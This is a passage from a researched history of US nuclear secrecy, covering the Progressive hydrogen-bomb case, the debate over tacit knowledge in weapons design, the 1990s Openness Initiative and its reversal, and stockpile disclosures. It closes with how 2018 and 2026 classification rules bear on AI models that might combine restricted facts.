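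He decided mainly by comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but the error could be corrected later. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning can justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm is large enough, because it takes little account of how likely the harm is. The government had claimed less than Warren feared, saying that publication would make other countries more likely to get thermonuclear weapons, or to get them sooner.

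Warren was reluctant to issue the order and first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapon scientists, media representatives and a lawyer. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed an out-of-court settlement and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. The parties did not agree to mediation, and on 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which would hold until a full trial. He believed that no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

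The secrecy of the evidence made the case harder to contest. The most important sworn statements were classified, so the court considered them in private. Morland and his editors refused the clearances they needed to read them, because the conditions would have restricted what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they had learned. Warren also decided not to hear the experts in person, so neither side could cross-examine the other's witnesses.

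### The disclosures that ended the case

The magazine's position improved when Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, visited the library at Los Alamos. Rotow had drawn up his own bomb designs earlier in the decade. On the open shelves he found a Livermore report from the 1950s with detailed information on hydrogen bombs, and the magazine's lawyers used this and a second report like it to argue that Morland's material was already public. The government answered that someone had declassified the reports by mistake. On 15 June Warren ruled that such an error did not put them in the public domain, and he kept the injunction in force.

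In April a group of Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn, complaining that sworn statements for the government had in effect confirmed that Morland was right, which nobody could have established from public sources. The department classified their letter, but copies were already circulating. In June *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed excerpts. The department obtained a court order against further publication, and two days later the newspaper printed the whole letter.

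One copy reached Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had already run a contest that would be won by the first person whose hydrogen bomb design was classified by the Department of Energy. On 27 August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, setting out what he had deduced from public sources and accusing several prominent scientists of leaking secrets without punishment. He sent copies to newspapers. The department classified this letter too and obtained an order to keep *The Daily Californian* from printing it, but the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, published it on 16 September.

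The government then dropped its cases as moot because a court order could no longer protect anything. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the magazine's appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue, and a year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the disclosures.

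The appeal judges therefore never decided whether the Atomic Energy Act covers what private people work out for themselves, or whether the Constitution allows it to. They might have ruled sooner, but the magazine's lawyers had waived the right to a fast appeal, and the injunction lasted about six months without review. The government may have been glad to avoid a ruling that could have struck down the born-secret doctrine. Many journalists also feared losing, because they expected the higher courts to find the risk too great, and *The Washington Post* had urged the magazine to give up. The case's only judicial opinion on the doctrine is a preliminary one by a single trial judge.

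The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) that the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to Morland's ideas, in effect officially confirmed some of them, and made collecting facts about hydrogen bombs a cause for civil libertarians. If the department had said nothing, foreign readers would have had to decide for themselves whether an amateur with an economics degree was right. But its officials could hardly have known in February that so many other people would publish too.

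### Weapon facts released one sentence at a time

Officials sometimes needed to admit something about weapons without revealing more. When Frank introduced the Nth Country briefings in the late 1960s, he told audiences that two facts were unclassified: the participants had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. He added that "any elaboration of these two statements" with details of the experiment was Secret Restricted Data.

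The Department of Energy's list of declassification decisions shows the same method applied to the hydrogen bomb. In 1972 the AEC declassified one sentence on the general role of fission in starting the fusion reaction, which people had discussed openly since the 1950s. In 1979, after the *Progressive* case collapsed, the department declassified another sentence, on the general principle Morland had written about. The entry includes the warning "Any elaboration of this statement will be classified."

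This reverses the AEC's 1956 approach to civilian reactors, which opened the whole subject apart from listed exceptions. For weapons, the government keeps everything secret except the specific sentences it releases. This suits its worry that a reader might combine a new sentence with those already released and infer something secret.

It also lets officials stop denying what has already been published. A department that still treated Morland's general principle as secret after November 1979 would have had to stop its own scientists from mentioning something that any subscriber could read in the magazine. But even a brief official confirmation helps a foreign designer, who can stop wondering whether the principle is correct and put people to work on the details.

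### Skills that nobody wrote down

The disputes over Phillips and Morland rested on the assumption that someone with the right information could do something dangerous with it. Frank had questioned this in his briefings. He said that after the war many people believed in "some secret to the atomic bomb" that could be passed to another country on a few pieces of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

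MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, developed this idea into a general argument. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. Their usual example is riding a bicycle, since most people who can ride could not explain how. Explicit knowledge survives as long as someone keeps the documents, but tacit knowledge can die with the people who have it. If weapon design depended on tacit knowledge and everyone stopped designing weapons for about two generations, later designers would have to reinvent much of the work instead of simply copying it from the archives.

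The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and specialists in the computer programs that simulate explosions. They had no clearances and did not ask about the features of particular weapons, so the conversations were about how designers work. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, summarises what they heard at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers insisted that the programs, which could run to a million lines, did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling fast as people retired.

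Designers had learned much of that judgement from nuclear tests, which showed them and their colleagues whose predictions were good. Many of those still working were apprehensive about the end of testing because they would have to rely much more on simulation. The Livermore reviewers' criticism of the Nth Country team is consistent with this. The team had the physics and the published literature but no experience of how far a calculation could be from the test result.

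The interviews are open to bias because weapons designers have reason to say that nobody could replace them, especially when governments are considering an end to testing and the designers' budgets are uncertain. Most of those interviewed also worked on advanced weapons, where small errors matter more than in a country's first bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi found further evidence in the history of the first programmes. By the spring of 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos had the basic idea of the bomb, and some expected the rest to be simple. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American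 bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it, with Stalin's full support and some of the best physicists in Europe. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. The British also tried to copy it, but they took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a significantly different design.

These comparisons suggest that documents were not enough, but they do not isolate tacit knowledge as the cause. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, and even skilled designers could not have tested a bomb before they had the material. Several British scientists had worked on the original bomb and brought some of its tacit knowledge home, yet Britain was slower still, so money and industry must have mattered too. A country with a perfect set of drawings could still lack any of the other things it needs for a bomb. *Tacit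 Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the Central Intelligence Agency's journal, lists some of them: nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in several trades, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

### What this means for secrecy on paper

If making weapons depends heavily on skill, most people who read a leaked document could not use it. The leak is then less dangerous than the document's classification suggests, and keeping the document secret is less valuable.

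As with centrifuges, the value of secrecy depends on who is seeking the information. Secrecy about weapon design mostly delays governments that already have good engineers and a supply of nuclear material. This is close to Warren's concern about a medium-sized nation and its blind alleys.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted limits to their argument. People in a new programme learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, and they can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and ordinary military technology. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and they thought South Africa had to some extent done so.

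That last concession matters most for terrorism. The Nth Country team was working for an imaginary government, which would want a reliable weapon with a predictable yield. In *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* (1974), written with the lawyer Mason Willrich, the former weapon designer Theodore Taylor warned that terrorists would need much less. A bomb far weaker than Hiroshima's could still kill a great many people in a crowded place. Terrorists could accept poor performance by military standards, so they could do without much of the judgement that the Los Alamos designers described.

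Even then, skill remains an obstacle. Selden, who went on to a long career in weapons work, thought after the attacks of September 2001 that a terrorist group could make a bomb, but only if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Such a group would also have less use for the government's remaining secrets, since many of them concern better weapons than it would need. The larger obstacle is the nuclear material, which a terrorist group could hardly produce and would have to steal or buy. Phillips had come to the same view in 1976, when he wrote his paper to argue for better protection of plutonium.

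## The Openness Initiative and its reversal, 1993 to the 2020s

On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first Secretary of Energy, told reporters that her department was releasing more information than ever before. She called the effort the Openness Initiative. It mainly served people who wanted to know how much plutonium the weapons programme had made, how many bombs it had tested, what it had spilled and whom it had exposed to radiation, whereas earlier releases had mostly served physicists, power companies, reactor exporters and others who wanted to use nuclear knowledge.

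### Why the releases became possible

O'Leary's speech that day, *Openness* (1993), began with the end of the Cold War. The government had left many tests unannounced so that the Soviet Union would not know to monitor them. By 1993 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin were discussing whether to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. O'Leary worried more about terrorists who might build a crude bomb, but knowing how many tonnes of plutonium the United States owned would not help them do so.

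Officials in her department had reached a similar view before she took office. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which the classification office had finished the year before, was the first fundamental review of nuclear weapons secrecy since the original Atomic Energy Act. During the study, the Soviet Union was breaking up, which weakened the case for hiding quantities from Moscow. Inspectors were also confirming that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, which strengthened the case for hiding methods from smaller countries.

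The department also faced a cleanup of its weapons plants that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure* (1993). Officials had to discuss that work with state governments and the plants' neighbours, who had little reason to believe them. In a 1992 survey that O'Leary quoted, only Congress ranked below the department's headquarters for public trust. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, described the department's credibility as "near zero" and noted that O'Leary acted against internal opposition. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, thought self-interest explained a good deal of the new openness. His *Openness and Secrecy at the Department of Energy* (2000) quoted the department's own statement that "no less than the future of the department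 was at stake".

Secrecy about the arsenal had also hidden the pollution, almost as a side effect. To conceal the number of bombs, officials had classified reactor power levels and plant output, along with many records that contained those figures. According to the Department of Energy's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997), reviewers could open Hanford's old files once officials had declassified the site's plutonium output, and the department put more than 270,000 pages of them online in December 1997. The files included a 1953 analysis of radioactive particles drifting off the site and answers that officials had prepared for reporters in 1954. A 1962 paper compared the cost of an artificial lake to hold contaminated reactor water with that of putting the water straight into the Columbia River, and concluded that the lake was not worth building.

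Keeping so many secrets also created a large backlog of documents to review, which O'Leary put at about 32 million pages. The department took an average of 18 months to answer a Freedom of Information Act request, and she wanted to cut that to three months within two years.

### What the announcements opened

The main announcements came in December 1993, June 1994 and February 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear* counted 119 declassification decisions in the June 1994 papers, and estimated that the Department of Energy had made about as many in a year or so as in the previous fifty years. That comparison overstates how much more was opened in the 1990s, because one decision in 1956 had opened almost all civilian reactor technology, but many of the subjects opened in the 1990s were new. The department's 1996 history of its plutonium and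 its fact sheet *Declassified Stockpile Data 1945 to 1994* supply some of the official figures below.

| Subject | What the department released | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 204 unannounced tests, 34 of which had released radiation into the atmosphere | Exact yields of many tests |
| Plutonium | 111.4 tonnes made or acquired from 1944 to September 1994, of which 99.5 tonnes remained | Amounts in particular weapons |
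| Highly enriched uranium | Size and location of the stocks | Amounts in particular weapons |
| Weapons stockpile | Yearly totals from 1949 to 1961 (earlier ones were already public) | Totals after 1961 |
| Fusion with lasers and similar methods | About 80 per cent of the information | The fifth that officials thought might help someone make weapons |

The number of secret tests surprised independent experts, who had estimated about 118, according to the Los Angeles Times. Although they had been looking for secret tests, they had missed more than 80. Arms control experts concluded that a worldwide ban on testing might be hard to verify if the United States could test without outsiders noticing.

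The Department of Energy released its plutonium figures in stages. In 1993 O'Leary gave about 89 tonnes as the amount produced for weapons and listed 33.5 tonnes held at eight locations. The 1996 history added 66.1 tonnes, a combined figure for the weapons stockpile and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers dismantle warheads. Readers could therefore work out the national total but not how much of it was in weapons. The department also disclosed that it no longer needed 38.2 of its 85.0 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. O'Leary wanted a public debate about how to dispose of the surplus, which would have been difficult without knowing its size.

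Another release concerned whether plutonium from power reactors could be used in a bomb. The government had admitted in 1977 that it had successfully tested a device made with such plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* adds that the test took place in Nevada in 1962 with a yield below 20 kilotons, and that the plutonium came from Britain. The department said it wanted people to understand the danger of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. It withheld the exact yield and the quantity and composition of the plutonium because these would help some would-be nuclear powers. Without the composition, outsiders cannot check how closely the test material resembled what a modern power station produces, so critics can still dispute the test's relevance.

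The United States needed British consent to disclose the British connection. According to Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, it obtained permission to publish the total amount of plutonium it had received from Britain between 1960 and 1979. The subject was sensitive for the British government. A minister told Parliament, in Hansard (1995), that the United States had promised in 1964 not to use plutonium from British civil reactors in its weapons programme. That promise came two years after the test, and the American fact sheet does not specify which British reactors had made the plutonium.

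O'Leary spoke most strongly about the radiation experiments on people, some of which AEC officials had kept secret in the 1940s to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. Congress and the press had already disclosed the outlines. She said that the government had conducted about 800 experiments, that doctors had injected 18 people with plutonium, and that by modern standards these patients could not have given informed consent. She withheld their names because of privacy law, not nuclear secrecy. Tara O'Toole, the official examining the records, thought most of the experiments had met the standards of their time. The Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Tests Still Go On, O'Leary Says* reported that O'Leary later told a Senate committee the department was still supporting between 200 and 260 experiments on people, none of them secret or without consent.

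Other departments were less willing to disclose information. In June 1994 the Defense Department stopped O'Leary from disclosing the current size of the arsenal, and some officials challenged the whole initiative. The Federation suspected these officials feared they would have to follow her example. It also noted that the government as a whole classified more information that year than the year before and declassified much less.

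### The review of 1995 to 1997

Early in 1995 the Department of Energy asked Albert Narath, the president of Sandia National Laboratories, to examine all its classification policies. In its letter to him, the department described this as the first top-to-bottom review since the Tolman Committee of 1945. The department's list of participants includes its own staff and staff from the Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All working group members held security clearances because they had to read the secrets they were judging. Historians, environmentalists and other outsiders could comment in writing and at two public meetings, and many wanted fewer secrets, with stronger protection, or "high fences", for those that remained.

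In the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), Narath's group proposed a new basic rule, under which classifiers would rely only on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security". Until then, they had tried to balance security against the benefits of publication to science, industry and public health. The Tolman Committee had listed the benefits that could justify a release. Under the new rule, nobody would have to show a benefit, and officials who could not explain the danger of releasing information would have to release it.

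The group also considered which information secrecy can protect, using distinctions from Quist. War plans and shipping dates depend on human decisions, so an enemy cannot discover them by research, but they often lose their importance after the event. Facts of nature last forever, and any competent scientist may find them. Technical methods fall in between, because a rival might miss a particular method for years or find a different one that works just as well. The group added that some facts of nature are well protected in practice because scientists can learn them only by exploding a nuclear weapon.

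The group was more cautious about weapons than its basic rule suggests. It advised experts to "err on the side of protection" when judging whether a fact would help a new nuclear power or a terrorist. It also held that old American designs could still be worth keeping secret, because a beginner might prefer them. It thought classification could delay but not prevent a country's first bomb, and could add much more to the time and cost of developing advanced weapons.

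Seven working groups reviewed more than 50 headquarters classification guides. Staff used these, along with about 800 local guides, to determine what to protect. The report does not include a total for the topics the groups examined. The naval reactor guide alone covered about 600 topics, but the Navy's programme reviewed that guide itself and proposed declassifying or downgrading 21 items.

| Recommendation | What it covered |
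|---|---|
| Declassify (62 topics) | Links between particular materials and weapons sites, most tritium processing, the remaining secrets of the Army's reactors, the production history of fully dismantled weapon types, many properties of lighter elements under extreme conditions |
| Keep secret | Detailed weapon design, nuclear test data and the computer programs based on them, the key technologies of enrichment, the tritium inventory |
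| Protect more strongly (137 topics) | The most sensitive facts about how warheads work and about the devices that prevent their unauthorised use |

Classifying the links between materials and sites had caused practical trouble. A plant might have to report hazardous waste to regulators while keeping secret that it had ever handled the substance involved. The group found that staff struggled to follow the rules literally and that a foreign government would learn little from most of these links.

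The decision on tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons, was closer. The United States had far more tritium than it needed, and a similar surplus was the group's reason for declassifying the plutonium and uranium totals. But half of any tritium stock decays in about twelve years, and the country had made none since 1988. If new production failed, a published inventory could eventually reveal a shortage, so the group left it secret.

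The group's list of the 62 topics was classified, so people could read that the topics should become public but not exactly what all of them were. One guide alone contained about 600 topics, so the releases were probably a small share of the whole.

Narath's group asked Congress for three changes. It wanted the definition of Restricted Data to cover only data "designated by the Secretary of Energy", which would have ended the born-secret reading. It also wanted the Secretary to have clear authority to reclassify information, because officials might release more if they could correct a mistake. Finally, it wanted to abolish Formerly Restricted Data, so that the Defense Department could decide about military facts without the Energy Department's agreement. An advisory panel under Richard Meserve supported the first change, urging the Secretary to back a law under which nothing would be classified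 without a positive act by the government (Meserve, 1997). Congress left "all data" in the definition and kept Formerly Restricted Data.

### The 1997 rule

On 22 December 1997 the Energy and Defense departments announced that they had agreed on about 70 areas for declassification. The same day Federico Peña, O'Leary's successor, signed the first federal regulation on how the Energy Department classifies and declassifies nuclear information. For fifty years officials had applied the Atomic Energy Act through internal orders, which a new Secretary could change without consulting anyone. Changing a regulation requires public notice and comment, and the department said it wanted to give up the "flexibility to abandon" openness.

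Agencies still follow a revised version of the rule, but it could not make anyone release information. By 2001 the Department of Energy reported that declassifications had become much rarer since the review and expected them to stay rare. Part of the decline occurred because the review had already dealt with the easier cases. The department had also promised an annual public report on Restricted Data, but the later reports collected by FAS cover two or three years at a time, and the last of them covers 2008 to 2010.

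### The laws of 1998 and 1999

Opposition had begun within days of O'Leary's first press conference, when the newspaper columnist Frank Gaffney compared her announcement to the attack on Pearl Harbor. It grew stronger after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994.

The next dispute was over other agencies' records. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the automatic declassification of most historical records over 25 years old. He exempted nuclear weapons information, but members of Congress feared that ordinary diplomatic and military files contained some of it, unmarked. The office that oversees classification across the government replied that agencies had declassified over 300 million pages in 25 years, mostly without reading each page, with no evidence of harm. Congress was not persuaded, and a provision now in the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and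 release* made the Energy Department check its own documents for Restricted Data before releasing them.

In 1998 Senator Jon Kyl and two colleagues complained that other agencies had released nuclear secrets by mistake. John Carlin, the national archivist, warned that reading every page of every file would be too expensive. That October Congress nevertheless passed the page-review law, known as the Kyl Amendment, which exempted records "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. By then agencies had declassified about 600 million pages under Clinton's order.

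In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox publicised allegations that China had stolen American weapon secrets. The allegations had some basis. In 2006 the department declassified the fact that China had obtained design information on one modern American warhead, according to FAS's list of declassification decisions. Several members of Congress went further than the committee and blamed O'Leary. Congressman Curt Weldon claimed at least four times that the Clinton administration had leaked a warhead design to *U.S. News & World Report*. Aftergood traced the drawing to a magazine artist who had worked from public information supplied by a private environmental group.

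Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, also linked the spying to the Openness Initiative when he proposed a second law in May 1999. The law extended the Kyl review to records that agencies had already declassified since 1995, so staff had to go back through hundreds of millions of pages. It did not affect O'Leary's releases. According to the Belfer Center, speakers at a Harvard meeting generally agreed that the spying allegations had almost stopped the Energy Department's progress towards openness. O'Leary had renamed the Office of Classification the Office of Declassification in 1993. Bill Richardson, Secretary of Energy from 1998, now gave it a title that mentioned neither classification nor declassification.

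### What the page reviews found

The Department of Energy's *Eighth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, one of the reports to Congress that the law required, describes one round of this work at the National Archives:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Additional public pages examined | About 1.5 million |
| Documents containing nuclear secrets | 166 |
| Pages in those documents | 10,568 |
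| Pages containing Restricted Data | 189 |
| Pages containing Formerly Restricted Data | 233 |

About one page in 3,500 contained a secret. The documents came from the State and Defense departments, which had released them with the National Archives between 1995 and 2000. None came from the Energy Department or its predecessors, the agencies whose openness Lott had blamed.

The figures also support the critics on one point. Of the 166 documents, 151 had wrong or missing markings, as members of Congress had predicted. A reviewer who checked only the markings would have missed many of them. To find them, reviewers had to read the pages, or at least know which files were likely to be mismarked.

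The report does not give the cost of the search, but it gives some idea of the effort, since the department had trained 1,783 people from other agencies to recognise nuclear secrets. The department also withdrew all 166 documents in full. Historians therefore lost access to more than 10,000 pages that contained no nuclear secrets, at least until someone could remove the 422 pages that did. Staff who reread old releases also had less time to release new files.

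A minor secret could hold up a lot of other material. Reviewers kept finding old references to retired weapons that had once been at American bases that were now closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Secrecy Policy Relaxed, a Bit* reports that such references delayed many documents until 2016, when the government declassified all facts of that kind.

### Whether the mistaken releases did harm

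The department argued that the pages could have done harm. Some of the Restricted Data concerned weapons of the 1950s and 1960s, which a new nuclear power would find easier to copy than modern ones. Foreign intelligence services also trust an official document more than a magazine article or a rumour, and a minor detail in one may confirm something they already suspect. Other pages revealed where the United States had kept weapons abroad, which could embarrass the governments that had accepted them.

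An earlier report by Richardson, which Aftergood quotes, found much less evidence of actual harm. It found compelling evidence in only one case that someone had obtained and used the information. That person was a researcher, and the information concerned the deployment of weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s.

The absence of other cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a foreign agent who copied a page would not have announced it. But the agent would have had to find a few pages among millions without knowing which boxes to open, and a government would then have needed nuclear material and engineers to use them. The mistaken releases therefore probably did little harm. The Restricted Data on early weapons was worth finding and removing, but most of what reviewers withdrew along with it was not.

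The stricter climate also harmed security. The United States suspended a programme in which American and Chinese scientists worked together on arms control techniques. A senior Los Alamos scientist, whom Aftergood does not name, said that new security rules were driving away recruits at a time when 60 per cent of weapon designers were over 50. He said that a newcomer needed five years of training under an experienced designer, and that much of what designers knew existed only in their heads. He feared that the rules would destroy the knowledge they were supposed to protect. Laboratory staff had an interest in lighter rules, but his account of how designers learn matches what MacKenzie and Spinardi had heard a few years earlier.

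### The list that became restricted

The department published seven editions of its list of declassification decisions between 1994 and 2001. It marked the eighth, dated 1 January 2002, "Official Use Only", a label for unclassified documents that officials do not want to circulate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* reports that the department released this edition only after the Federation requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and that it was the last of the series.

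The label was strange because the facts in the catalogue were no longer secret. The edition appeared less than four months after the attacks of September 2001, when officials across the government were rethinking what terrorists might learn from public documents. They may have worried, as the government had in the *Progressive* case, that facts harmless on their own could be dangerous together. But nearly all of the contents had already appeared in the seventh edition, so the restriction could have protected very little.

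The Department of Energy later put the 2002 edition on its website, where it is still available on the *Openness Policy* page. For later years, readers depend largely on memoranda that the Federation has obtained by request. Its collection runs to August 2020 and includes the declassification of updated plutonium inventories (2011) and of the past presence of nuclear weapons on Okinawa (2015). One entry, from April 2018, reads "Declassification of [DELETED]", with the declassified fact removed from the announcement.

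### The size of the stockpile

Openness has depended on who was in office, most clearly in the case of the number of warheads in the American stockpile. That number is Formerly Restricted Data, so the Energy and Defense departments must both agree to release it. O'Leary was able to publish the totals only for years up to 1961.

In May 2010 the Obama administration disclosed that the stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads the previous September, and released yearly totals back to 1945. The Federation of American Scientists called this the first time any administration had revealed the current size of the arsenal. The Pentagon said greater openness would help efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and negotiate further reductions. The government then released new figures almost every year, including in March 2018 under the first Trump administration.

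| Stockpile at the end of September | Warheads | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5,113 | May 2010 |
| 2014 | 4,717 | April 2015 |
| 2017 | 3,822 | March 2018 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | October 2021 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | July 2024 |

In April 2019 the same administration refused to release the next figure. InDaily's *US nuclear warhead tally a state secret under Trump* (2019) reported that the administration gave no explanation. The Federation of American Scientists learned that the Defense Department had objected and the Energy Department had not, as in 1994. Narath's group had wanted to give the Defense Department sole control over such numbers, which would have led to the same refusal. The administration refused again the following year. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the administration's reason was the need to protect efforts to deter other nuclear powers.

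The Biden administration resumed publication in October 2021, but this policy did not last either. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* reported that the two departments twice rejected requests for a newer number in 2023, shortly before American diplomats were due to use a Vienna conference to urge other countries to be more open. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, published the next figure in July 2024. The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* noted that the same release showed only 69 retired warheads dismantled in the previous year, the fewest since 1994.

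Withholding the size of the stockpile hid little in the short term. Early in 2021 the Federation of American Scientists estimated it at 3,800 warheads. Later that year, the Federation's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* reported that this estimate had been only 50 too high. Foreign intelligence services probably did at least as well. But the Federation's estimate started from the official figure for 2017, and such estimates become less reliable the longer a government publishes nothing.

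Publishing the size of the stockpile has also had a limited effect abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* credits the American example with leading Britain and France to reveal more about their arsenals, but Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had not followed. Americans can still use the figure to check whether their government is keeping its promises to reduce the arsenal. The Federation could do so in 2021, when the new figure showed a reduction of only 72 warheads in three years.

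The September 2023 count appears to be the latest the government has published. For later years, analysts outside the government have returned to making their own estimates. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that about 1,930 warheads are in storage as a reserve and says that several hundred of them are due to retire before 2030.

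## Today's secrecy rules and AI systems that can produce nuclear information

The basic rules on nuclear secrecy have changed little since 1997, although successive administrations changed their policy on publishing the size of the stockpile. On the broad reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the rules apply to a company that trains an AI model as well as to a weapons laboratory. It is much less clear how they would work at such a company, because they were written for people who produce documents, which officials can read before publication, while an AI model composes a new answer for each person who asks.

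### The 2018 regulation and the 2026 order

When the Department of Energy revised its 1997 regulation in 2018, it received only one relevant comment, about the deadline for appeals. The revision added a requirement that officials deciding whether to release a fact consider whether it would help terrorists as well as foreign governments. Other changes made it somewhat harder for outsiders to get information. The department began charging people who ask it to review a document for declassification. It exempted weapon blueprints and engineering documents from such requests because reviewing them took a great deal of work and led to the release of very little. It also ended an annual report for which it had received one request since 1997.

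Two older ideas in the regulation matter for AI. The department warns that the open literature may contain facts that are still classified, so cleared employees who draw on it must submit their drafts for review. The regulation also allows classification by compilation, in which officials classify a collection of facts that would be harmless separately.

On 5 August 2026, the Department of Energy replaced its 2011 internal order on handling weapon information inside the government with *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026). The new order covers all Formerly Restricted Data and any Restricted Data that concerns weapons. To see this information, a person must have a security clearance and need to know it for a lawful government task. Some of it falls into narrower categories called Sigmas, which have extra access rules.

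| Category | What it covers | Status under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma 14 | Ways in which someone might misuse an American weapon or block its authorised use | Active |
| Sigma 15 | The systems that prevent unauthorised use | Active |
| Sigma 18 | Information that would help another country or group copy a proven American weapon | Abolished |
| Sigma 20 | Improvised nuclear devices | Active |

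The information in Sigma 18, which included complete weapon designs, remains secret and still requires a clearance even though the category has been abolished. But the department removed an extra check on material that could let a foreign government build a weapon without testing it, and did not explain why in the order. It had already abolished ten older categories in 2011, so it may have found so many labels cumbersome.

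The order never mentions AI, but one of its requirements would be hard to meet with an AI model. A computer network that holds weapon data must let people see only the information they need. A laboratory can do this with ordinary files by restricting who can open each one. A model trained on those files might combine several in one answer, including some the user had no right to see. The laboratory would have to limit the model to people cleared for everything in its training material, or train separate models for separate groups.

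The order binds only the department's staff and the contractors whose contracts include it. For an AI company without such a contract, the relevant rules are in the Act and the 2018 regulation's short section on private information.

### The blank plutonium summary

Officials can also withhold nuclear information that is not classified. In 2024 Congress asked for a new study of aging in plutonium pits, the cores of American nuclear weapons. JASON, a group of scientists that has long advised the government, finished it in March 2026. It wrote an unclassified summary, as it had for two earlier studies that the government published.

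The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the weapons programme, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. In July the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) sent a copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) with the word "Unclassified" on the cover and all the text removed. The NNSA cited the exemption for privileged internal communications, such as advice that officials receive before making a decision, and did not claim that the text was secret. The cover also limited distribution to the NNSA and its contractors, giving "Critical Technology" as the reason.

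The study mattered because the NNSA wants to spend tens of billions of dollars making new pits and has often cited ageing as a reason. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing science that contradicted its plans.

The NNSA released the summary on 7 August, about three weeks after the group had complained in public. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reports that JASON found no changes that cast doubt on the weapons' current performance. JASON also encouraged the NNSA to keep building the capacity to make pits, in case ageing caused problems later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) emphasises the first finding and passes over the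 second. The summary weakens the case for urgency, which JASON had made in 2019 when it called for production to resume "expeditiously", but it does not support abandoning the programme.

The full report remains unavailable. The episode also exposes a gap in the 2018 regulation, which bars officials from using classification to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The ban does not apply when an agency withholds an unclassified document on other grounds. Requesters can still appeal within the agency under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the appeal fails, and the requester in this case also complained publicly.

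### Test reports that AI might combine

That same month, the Defense Department gave a newer reason for withholding unclassified information. Its weapons testing office publishes annual reports on whether major weapons work, and they often describe faults. On 30 July the office restricted 25 years of these reports to people with a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. According to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, the department said adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

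These reports are mainly about aircraft, ships and other equipment outside the scope of Restricted Data. But the department's reason closely resembles the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that public facts can become dangerous when someone combines them. The government tried in 1979 to stop one writer from publishing his combination, while in 2026 it withdrew sources whose individual facts were not secret, to prevent anyone from combining them.

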